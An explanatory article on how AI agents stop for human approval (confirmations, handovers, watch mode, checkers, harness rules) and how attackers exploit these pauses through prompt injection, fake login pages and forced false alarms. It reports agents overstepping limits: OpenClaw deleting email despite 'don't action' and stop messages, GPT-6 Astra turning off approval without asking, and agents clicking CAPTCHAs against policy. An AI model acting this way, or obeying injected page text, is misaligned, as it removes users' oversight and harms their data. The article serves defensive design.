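# How AI agents pause for human help, and how attackers exploit the pause

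## What it means for an agent to stop and ask

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. People use agents to book tables, answer messages, buy goods and edit files. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers build agents to stop and ask a person for help before a payment, at a login page, at a CAPTCHA (a test to tell human visitors from automated ones), or when something on the screen looks like an attack. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that all of them relied on a person for part of their security, through rules written in advance, limits on what the agent could reach, or approval of single actions. Fifteen of the 21 asked for approval while the agent was running.

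A pause protects the user only if the agent stops when it should and the person answering can tell what is going on. An attacker who controls a web page the agent visits, or a message it reads, can interfere with both.

### The loop, and where it can stop

An agent works in a loop of observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, observed the screen through screenshots and acted by clicking and typing (*Operator System Card*, 2025). The model chooses each action, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, moves the mouse, sends the email or runs the command, then returns the result for the next round.

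This division of labour leaves two places for a pause. The model can ask a question instead of acting, or the harness can hold an action that the model has already chosen. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a harness for personal agents, has both. When the model calls a tool that needs the user's consent, the harness halts, saves the pending call (the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call) and sends the person a request. The person can approve, deny or change the call. Either the call then runs or the model receives a denial, which it can take into account in its next choice. The model asks a question when it determines that it lacks information. SemaClaw routes both kinds of pause through the same channel, but a rule in code triggers a hold, while a question depends on the model noticing that it ought to ask. Text on a web page is therefore much more likely to influence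 whether the model asks a question than whether the harness holds a call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch test results from a link in a clinic's email. The agent opens the email and follows the link to a page that shows a CAPTCHA, then a login form, then a button that downloads the file. Each could be a trigger, a cue that makes the agent or its harness pause, and each needs something different from the user.

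### Kinds of pause

Before a download, an agent would naturally pause for confirmation, so that the person can approve or reject the action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before finalizing actions that affect the world outside the conversation, such as making a purchase or sending an email. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in the background through a cloud browser, shows the person an approval card with the proposed action, its destination and its content. Claude Duet needs fresh approval for every payment and every new account.

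The login usually leads to a handover, in which the person takes control and completes the step. OpenAI called this "takeover mode" when it launched Operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a later product that the company has since withdrawn, describes how the agent paused at the login and prompted the user to take over its browser. The system captured no screenshots while the user typed, which kept the password from the model. When the user returned control, the agent tried to resume its work, and sometimes it had to ask again. A CAPTCHA also suits a handover because its purpose is to establish that a human is present.

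A person can also start the handover. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of tests for agents in professional software, a human expert either watches the agent and takes control when it goes wrong, or waits for the agent to ask for help with a particular step.

During 2026, some logins in OpenAI's products changed from handovers to confirmations. In August, ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, began to pause at logins and show a form. What the user types there goes straight to the remote browser and stays invisible to the model, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Since December 2, OpenAI's always-on agents, which it calls dots, can sign in with a saved password once the user approves, as Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains. The user now confirms a request instead of typing a password, and that approval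 is broad because the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

Some products also have a supervised mode, in which the agent keeps working only while someone watches. On sites where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as email services, Operator's "watch mode" halted the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. The person's absence triggers this kind of pause, whatever the agent is doing. If watch mode applied to the clinic's site, a user who left after the login would return to find that the agent had not yet done the download.

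If an action is blocked outright, the person cannot approve it. Duet will not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user agrees. The cloud browser that ChatGPT Work uses blocked every login when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that a task would stop if a site required sign-in and might stop at a CAPTCHA. The clinic errand would have ended at the sign-in page, which the agent would have handed back to the user. Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out sign-ins shortly before the new login form appeared.

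The remaining kind is a question about an unclear request. If the clinic's email contains two links, one for a blood test and one for a scan, the agent may ask which one the user meant. The answer gives the agent information but doesn't grant it permission.

### Why a model confuses a page with its user

Prompt injection is text or images that an agent finds in material it reads and mistakes for instructions it should follow. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says these instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In the clinic example, they could be in the email or on the results page.

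The mistake is easy to make because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the email and the page as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with the older one of SQL injection. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat the input as data whatever it contains. The same fix can't be applied to a language model, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

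Telephone networks once had a similar weakness because commands to the switches travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could issue commands by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a new signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel and was standard by the 1980s.

Model developers have tried to build something like a second channel by tagging each stretch of text as coming from the user, from a tool such as the browser, or from the model itself, and training the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these tags control which source a model internally treats text as coming from. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different tags, so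 that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took messages written by real users and tagged them as tool output, as a web page would be. Despite the new tags, the probes across four models gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the messages were user text, and at most 20% that they were tool output.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file, using the same command in varying surroundings. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether larger models represent their sources in the same way.

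Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker produced in chat. Failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which an agent must read to do its work. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into using its authority on their behalf. He advises developers to constrain its actions with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. A pause that the harness enforces is one such safeguard.

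### What the attacker controls

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or the website may be hostile. The concern here is hostile websites, and also hostile messages. The attacker controls a page or a message, but not the model, the harness, or the user, who wants a legitimate task done.

The attacker may have sent the clinic's email, may run the page behind the link, or may only have left a comment on a genuine page. Someone who runs the page decides whether a CAPTCHA appears, what the login form looks like and what the download button delivers. The attacker still cannot press the user's approve button. Anthropic describes Duet's approval card as sitting outside the model, so that nothing the agent reads can answer it. The attacker has to influence either the model, which chooses the action the card will show,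 or the person, who may be looking at the same page.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and regularly hears false complaints. Employers cap these refunds because they expect some false complaints to succeed. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. When a check detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

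An attacker in this position can exploit a pause in three ways.

- **The attacker prevents it.** The agent takes text on the clinic's page for the user's permission, say, and downloads the file without asking. The result is a missed pause, a case in which the agent should have stopped for a person and did not. Pauses that rest on the model's own judgement are the most exposed, and they are imperfect even with nobody interfering: in OpenAI's tests Operator failed to ask in roughly one case in twelve that called for it.
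- **The attacker forces it when nothing is wrong.** The page presents a trigger at a harmless step, the agent stops, and the results do not arrive until someone comes back to look. This is a false alarm that somebody has caused on purpose. One costs a little time, while a long run of them also wears down the user's attention.
- **The pause occurs and the person is misled.** The clinic's login page is a copy. The agent stops at it, quite correctly, and the user types a real password into the attacker's form. Better triggers would not have helped, because the trigger worked. Anthropic warns Duet's users that attackers could imitate its password form, and ChatGPT Work has a second model look for signs of phishing before the user signs in.

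### Why agents do not ask at every step

An agent that asked about everything would save its user little time. In the clinic example, it would ask before opening the inbox, the email and the link, and then again at the CAPTCHA, the login and the download. The problem is worse with coding agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a single instruction to reorganize part of a program can set off dozens of approval prompts, turning users into "OK-button machines". Agents such as Duet and dots also work while their users are away, and would spend most of that time waiting if they needed an answer at every step.

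Approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as approval requests pile up, is arguably a bigger problem than the lost time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) observes that reviews get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) connects this with long-standing research on alarm fatigue and on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion unchecked. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason to limit Duet's requests, since "too many requests teach people to tap through them". An agent that always asked would never miss a necessary pause, but the person reviewing its requests would pay less attention and be easier for an attacker to mislead.

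Designers therefore have to choose when an agent should ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent always ask before an irreversible action and generally take a reversible one without asking, with extra caution when an action is costly or new, affects other people, or depends on an uncertain reading of the request. By that standard, the agent can open the clinic's email without asking. The download is harder to classify because the user can delete the file but may have opened it first. Designers can also remove the need to ask. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer steps a person can reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message.

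Another way to ask the user less often is to have a second model judge whether each action fits what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues doubt that this can replace approval, because the user's request is often too vague to serve as a standard and an attack that fools the first model may also fool the second. In April 2026 they found no production system that used such a check. But by October Duet was running one on each action, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among its safeguards. Both companies still ask the user as well.

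## How the pause is built and what sets it off

A developer who wants an agent to ask before it downloads a file can put that rule in the model, a checker, or the harness. The model can learn the rule in training or read it in its instructions. A checker is a separate program, usually a second model, that reads the screen or the agent's proposed action. In the harness, the rule becomes a fixed permission setting, such as a list of sites the agent may visit. Products often combine these approaches because each uses different information and so fails in different circumstances.

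### Rules the model learns or reads

The model reads the user's request, the developer's instructions, the task history and the latest page or screenshot, then outputs either the next action or a question to the user. This makes the trigger flexible, since a trained model can recognise a checkout page that no developer has seen before, but also unreliable, because text on the page can influence whether the model pauses.

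OpenAI's January 2025 tests of Operator, though dated, show how a company measures such a trigger. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were severe or hard to undo: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

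OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The benefit depends on the user spotting the error when the agent asks. A wrong recipient is fairly easy to catch, but a user can easily miss that a reminder is set for Thursday instead of Wednesday and approve it.

In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it should have. This measure, called recall, does not count false alarms, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. Operator was supposed to refuse some requests outright, such as banking transactions, and did so 94% of the time on a synthetic test set.

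The average changed little over the next six months. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a new version of Operator, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, which followed in July. The company considers that an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. On the most serious actions, the agent scored 100% for payments and for changes to a document's permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

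These models had a single confirmation policy trained into them, so changing the policy meant changing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the company instead trained the model to follow the confirmation policy in its instructions, which combines platform rules for high-risk actions with rules that a developer can write. OpenAI can now fix a gap in the policy by editing text, and a developer can make the agent stricter about actions such as deleting files. But the pause depends more heavily on the model giving those instructions more authority than the text of a web page, which appears later in the same input.

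OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much difference a written confirmation policy makes. The company tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales applications. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could still be completed safely. Each model was tested once with the policy in its instructions and once without.

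| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (data sent where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, the policy prevented more than half of the bad outcomes and about four-fifths of the unauthorized transactions. It could help Astra much less because training had already removed most of the problem, and Astra's rate of data exfiltration did not fall. A plausible reason is that disclosures are often harder to recognise than purchase buttons. An instruction to ask before sharing private data doesn't help if the model fails to recognise that the text it is pasting into a form is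 private.

A model's behavior can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5's caution would have had to test for it again in GPT-5.6.

### How missed pauses add up

Many tasks contain more than one risky step, and the chance of missing a pause grows with each one. Suppose a task has ten steps that each call for a confirmation, and the agent asks at each one with a probability of 0.92, independently of the others. The probability that it asks at all ten is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 0.43, which leaves a 57% chance that it misses at least one. With the May 2025 recall of 94%, that chance would be 46%. The agent would need a recall of about 99.5% to bring it under 5%.

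Real steps are probably not independent, partly because an agent can be much more likely to ask before some kinds of action than others, and an average hides this. If an agent always asked in 16 of 20 categories and asked only 60% of the time in the other four, its average would still be 92%. Ten steps from the reliable categories would then carry no risk of a missed pause, while ten from the weak ones would produce at least one miss more than 99% of the time. ChatGPT agent's results suggest similar unevenness, since they were nearly perfect on critical actions but 91% overall.

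Steps in the same task also share causes of failure. An agent that has misread the request, or lost track of an instruction to ask, is likely to miss several pauses in a row. In the extreme case, it asks either at every step or at none. The chance of missing at least one pause then falls to 8%, but an agent that misses one misses all ten. The expected number of missed pauses is 0.8 whether the failures are linked or independent.

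Repeated attacks give some evidence that such failures can be far from independent. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach about 79% after eight attempts. The reported rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, presumably because almost every attempt failed in some situations while early attempts succeeded in others. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

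Long tasks may have the opposite effect and make each new step riskier than the last. OpenAI tested this on dots by giving them chains of related tasks in one persistent environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without notice, and it had to infer the limits from business records and earlier decisions. A moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate only to about 14%. No run led to a severe breach. The test counted every kind of overstep, so it is only indirect evidence about missed pauses.

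Dots handled explicit changes better. In a related test, the environment changed during a single task, for example because someone revoked a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission changed openly.

### The same request, three outcomes

A model can also behave differently across runs of the same task. In 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that Comet sometimes refused because something about the site looked wrong, and sometimes paused and asked the user to complete the checkout by hand. On other runs it put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and paid without asking.

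Some variation like this is expected, because language models usually choose each word with some randomness. Two runs can diverge early, so the model can reach the checkout with a different history each time. For example, it may have remarked on an odd web address in one run and gone straight to the product page in another.

Guardio does not say how many times it ran the test, so nobody can work out how often Comet paid. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that AI browsers need protection, and Comet may have changed since the test. Still, one browser produced all three outcomes on one shop, so a user who saw an agent stop at a checkout last week can't be confident that it will stop there today. A fake shop receives many visits, so it can make money even if agents pay on only some of them.

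### An instruction that disappeared

An agent can fail to pause even when no attacker is involved and the user has explicitly asked it to. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had the agent OpenClaw work on her email. Her own posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, give the fullest account. She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox.

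Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, software condenses the earlier parts. Yue believes compaction removed her instruction. The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it four messages, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

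Compaction is a good explanation, but it has not been established. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. A leftover "be proactive" instruction could have made matters worse once her own instruction was gone.

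Whatever the exact cause, Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in a conversation. A trained habit of asking before deleting might have provided some backup. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under one label. Operator selects them, says that it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed, although the user has just requested the deletion. A rule in the harness would have been safer still. If OpenClaw's harness had held every delete command until Yue approved it, compaction could not have removed the rule, because the rule would never have been in the text being condensed. Her messages telling OpenClaw to stop also went to the model as more conversation, whereas a stop button in the harness works whether or not the model complies.

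### A second model that checks the first

A checker has a narrower job than the agent. It may check the current screen for signs of an attack, or check whether a proposed action fits the user's request. Based on the checker's verdict, the harness pauses the agent, blocks it or lets it continue.

Operator had a checker of the first type, which examined the screen and paused the agent when it detected a suspected prompt injection. OpenAI tested the model on 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Without any mitigations, 62% of them worked. With written warnings alone, 47% did, and after further training, 23% did. The checker caught 76 of 77 attacks from testing sessions (99% recall), and the one it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on the model. Nine in ten of its alerts were correct (90% precision).

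The precision figure comes from a test set full of attacks, but attacks are rare in ordinary browsing. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would produce about 34 false alarms for every correct warning, so only about 3% of its warnings would be real. If each task took 50 screens, about one task in six would include a false alarm.

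Developers can update a checker quickly, without retraining the agent. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Before that, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks. Checkers that rely on lists of known threats also have difficulty detecting new ones. Guardio's fake shop loaded normally in Comet even though Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites, was active.

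Auto-review checks actions proposed by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do limited damage. Before certain commands run outside the sandbox, a second model judges whether they are safe. If the model judges a command unsafe, the system blocks it and tells the agent to avoid similar actions. This helps only if the agent accepts the refusal, and in tests GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried again where GPT-6 Astra did not.

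To adapt Auto-review for dots, OpenAI needed examples of actions that lacked permission. It had a model edit records of its employees' dots, for instance by removing the user's permission from a message. It made 30 examples for each of six kinds of problem, and replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review would refuse ordinary work. Auto-review generally performed well, but did somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action, a weakness that Wang and colleagues had predicted in such checks.

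Anthropic's browser agent uses a similar comparison to block actions that do not match the user's request, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic also reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in an evaluation it first developed for the agent's pilot, even with its additional detectors switched off. Those tests ran in Claude Cowork, a related product.

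A small share of attacks still succeed in harder tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a set of Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies may not have used the same attacks or settings, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking their models.

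OpenAI also tested dots against hostile email by sending them 50,000 simulated messages, and none of the 16,600 attacks among them succeeded. In the runs that the company inspected, dots often set a suspicious request aside and told the user about it or asked what to do, so an attack could itself trigger a pause. Human testers found some weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation before disclosing sensitive information. After OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy, the problem went away in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

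### One click through Google's interface

Google sells developers a model that operates a computer, and its documentation, *Computer use*, shows how a checker's decision leads to a pause. Suppose the clinic's page makes patients tick a box to accept its terms before they can see their results. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, in this case a click at position 60, 100 on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with a short statement of its purpose. An internal safety system can attach a decision to the action, with an explanation.

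The decision can be to allow the action, require confirmation or block it. If the action is allowed, the developer's program converts the position into pixels and clicks. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click would land at 86, 90. If confirmation is required, the program should show the user the explanation and wait for an answer. If the user agrees, the program clicks, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with a note that the user has acknowledged the warning. If the action is blocked, the program should stop or handle the interruption some other way.

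Google's service only supplies a label, and the developer's program has to do the stopping. In Google's sample code, the function that should ask the user prints the explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE". A comment marks where the real question belongs, but if a developer forgot to replace this placeholder, the program would approve every confirmation automatically. Google's service would then receive the same acknowledgement as if a person had read the warning and agreed.

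Seven built-in categories help determine when the system requires confirmation:

- payments, retail checkout and regulated goods
- changes to health, financial or government records
- emails, chat messages and drafts
- new accounts
- changes to files, including sharing and deletion
- cookie banners and privacy prompts, which the user has to handle personally
- terms of service and other contracts

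The clinic's tick box would fall into the last of these. Developers can switch some categories off. Google gives the example of an agent that archives old log files and would otherwise have to ask about routine changes. A separate detector, off by default, scans screenshots for prompt injection and blocks the agent if it finds any.

Google covers CAPTCHAs, which are not among the seven, in a sample set of instructions that it suggests developers adapt. The sample forbids the model to solve a CAPTCHA, even if it can, and tells it to ask the user. It also covers logins and downloads, and tells the model to fill in forms and write messages but stop just before the final click. So under Google's system a payment can trigger a pause through the built-in checker, while a pause at a CAPTCHA may depend on what the developer wrote and whether the model follows it. Developers who copy the Java version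 of the sample get incomplete instructions, because it refers to "the following categories" and then leaves them out. The Python version lists all the situations that call for a pause.

Developers can also give the model a tool for handing control to the user. In Google's example, the agent must give a reason when it calls this tool, which it does when an action seems unsafe or ambiguous. The handover therefore still depends on the model's judgement. The example also removes the ordinary click from the model's available actions, and that restriction holds whatever the model decides.

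### Permission rules in the harness

A fixed rule determines whether an action runs, waits for approval or is refused. It uses only a few inputs, which may include the tool the agent has called, the details of the call, the site's address and whether the user is present. The same inputs give the same result on every run, whatever text the page contains.

The hard part is writing rules that match the actions people care about. If an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the harness can hold every call to that tool. But a browser agent does nearly everything by clicking and typing, and the harness receives each click as a pair of coordinates, whether it accepts the clinic's terms or closes an advertisement. In Google's system, the model also outputs a purpose for each click, but if it has misunderstood the page, the purpose will probably be wrong too. This is one reason browser agents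 depend so much on checkers that can interpret the screen.

Rules about sites are easier to enforce. Google recommends at least a blocklist of prohibited sites, but considers it more secure to limit the agent to an allowlist of approved ones. A blocklist would have stopped Comet at Guardio's shop only if someone had already reported the shop. An allowlist would have stopped the agent there, but also at every legitimate shop that nobody had added yet.

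Operator's watch mode combined a rule about sites with a rule about the user, letting the agent work on sensitive sites only under supervision. OpenAI kept the mode for ChatGPT agent, where it came on when the agent entered a sensitive place, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Watch mode has an advantage over confirmations because it doesn't need the model to recognise its own mistakes. But it can only detect activity, so a user who moves the mouse now and then while reading something else would satisfy it. It also prevents users from leaving the agent to work alone, which is the main attraction of products such as dots.

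Another advantage of holding an action over asking a question is that the action cannot run until an answer arrives. A model that asks may not wait for a proper reply. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found, in simulated security exercises, that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A harness that waits for a checker's verdict also needs a rule for what to do if no verdict arrives in time, since the checker may be slow or unavailable. The harness can fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it.

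An agent with enough access can change the permission rules that require human approval. In one simulated task, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing software tests. Astra enabled every action available to the helper and turned off approval for individual actions without asking the user first. A developer can prevent this by keeping the approval settings where the agent can't edit them.

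## The CAPTCHA as a signal to stop

When an agent stops before a payment, the user can catch a mistake that would cost them money. A pause at a CAPTCHA mostly serves the site's owner, who wanted a human visitor, while a user trying to book a table gets a small chore. Users therefore have little reason to like this pause, and a developer whose agent gets past CAPTCHAs unaided has a more convenient product to sell.

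### Why developers leave CAPTCHAs to people

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Tricked Into Solving CAPTCHAs* attributes the rule to ethics, law and platform policy. All three reflect the abuse that CAPTCHAs exist to prevent. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that without CAPTCHAs, automated programs can open fake accounts, copy protected content, fill forms with spam and exploit promotions. A site may show a CAPTCHA before a search, a login or a checkout when its traffic starts to look automated. An agent that solved CAPTCHAs on request would give anyone with a subscription a way past these checks.

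If a CAPTCHA doesn't stop an agent from doing something abusive, the agent's other guardrails might not either. hCaptcha gave five browser agents, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude Computer Use, abusive tasks such as resetting another person's password, and they completed 81 of 89. hCaptcha sells CAPTCHAs, so it has an interest in this result.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* explains that sites expect crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to be open about what they are and to follow the site's directives. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots for failing to do so. An agent that books one table for one person is not a crawler in this sense, but a CAPTCHA is still a fairly plain sign that the site's owner does not want automated visitors past that point.

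The last reason to stop is that an agent that ticks "I am not a robot" makes a false statement on its user's behalf. Having an honest user who wants an ordinary thing done does not settle the matter, as an example in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025) shows. When a popular product goes on sale, 10,000 customers might each send an agent to buy one, or a single reseller might send 10,000 agents to buy them all. The two cases look the same to a traditional security system.

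A CAPTCHA crudely separates ordinary customers from a bulk reseller by requiring a few seconds of human attention per purchase. At ten seconds each, ordinary customers would barely notice, while a reseller making 10,000 purchases would need about 28 hours. If agents solve the CAPTCHAs, neither has to spend that time, so the CAPTCHA no longer separates them.

However, the reseller can buy that attention cheaply. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial solving services charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, or $1 to $50 for 10,000. So the rule probably does more to keep mainstream agents from taking part in abuse than to stop a determined abuser.

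Only a handover to the user meets a site's requirement for a human, because an agent that asks for confirmation still solves the CAPTCHA itself. Developers' documents blur this distinction. When OpenAI introduced the model behind Operator, it said the model sought confirmation for "responding to CAPTCHA forms". Google's sample instructions forbid the model from ever solving a CAPTCHA, then require it to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions". A model could reasonably read the second instruction as permission to solve the CAPTCHA once the user agrees.

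### Unable or unwilling

An agent that never gets past a CAPTCHA may be unable to solve it or may have a rule against trying, and the two look alike from outside. Ousat and colleagues built seven test sites with login forms, protected them with four widely used bot checks, and gave each agent 20 attempts at each. Two products, Manus and Comet, never got through. Manus often found the check and interacted with it but could not complete it. Comet declined to fill in or submit the forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication, which the researchers interpreted as a safety policy. Since Comet objected to the login itself, the test shows little about how it would treat a CAPTCHA elsewhere, such as on a search page.

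A better model could raise Manus's score from zero to a high one without a policy change. Comet's score will stay at zero as long as its policy remains in place and the model follows it. SecurityWeek reports that people can persuade a ChatGPT agent to break its rule against solving CAPTCHAs.

An agent can also break the rule without being persuaded to. BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* describes a video of Operator dealing with image CAPTCHAs, which an early user posted days after OpenAI launched the agent.

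A similar report about ChatGPT agent spread much further in July 2025. According to Futurism, a Reddit user posted two screenshots in which the agent described its work step by step and clicked the "I am not a robot" button on what appeared to be a link-conversion site. The agent faced no image puzzle, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through “I am not a robot” verification* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article. It had passed Cloudflare's behavioral screening, which decides whether a visitor gets a puzzle. Many headlines still treated this as AI defeating CAPTCHAs.

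The evidence is also thin. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* notes that nobody had independently verified the screenshots, and lists an article reporting failed attempts to reproduce the behavior. If the screenshots are genuine, they show a lapse in policy. Ticking a box takes no skill, and Cloudflare let the agent through because of its browser and how the browser behaved.

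Sometimes the software running the agent's browser solves the CAPTCHA, rather than the model. In October 2025, Willison (2025) tried Google's new computer-use model in a demonstration hosted by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, and wrote that the model had solved a CAPTCHA on Google's own search page. He withdrew the claim after learning that Browserbase's software had solved it while the model was still processing its next step. Browserbase lists CAPTCHA solving among its features. The cloud versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern, which got past image checks in the tests by Ousat and colleagues, also have their own solving systems.

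Choosing a model that always stops at CAPTCHAs therefore doesn't guarantee that the product will ever stop at them. Anyone who wants the pause has to check the browser service as well as the model.

### What agents can solve

In 2025, agents still commonly stopped at CAPTCHAs because they could not solve them. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues assembled 225 puzzles of 20 types, which agents had to solve in a browser by clicking, dragging and typing. Humans solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. Agents failed partly because they overthought the puzzles and partly because they misunderstood the interface.

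*CaptchaAgent* (2026), from October, returned to the same puzzles and reached 46.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, by adding software that structures the model's visual reasoning and checks its answers. An ordinary browser agent with the same model scored between 21% and 26%, so the added software roughly doubled the result. Because the paper tested no current models, 46.8% is a poor guide to what they can do.

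Song and colleagues tested newer models on ten families of CAPTCHA in June 2026. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Opus scored above 96% on eight of the ten families, but only 55.5% on clicking icons in the right order and 63.0% on rearranging a board. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company and generation, averaged only 35.4%.

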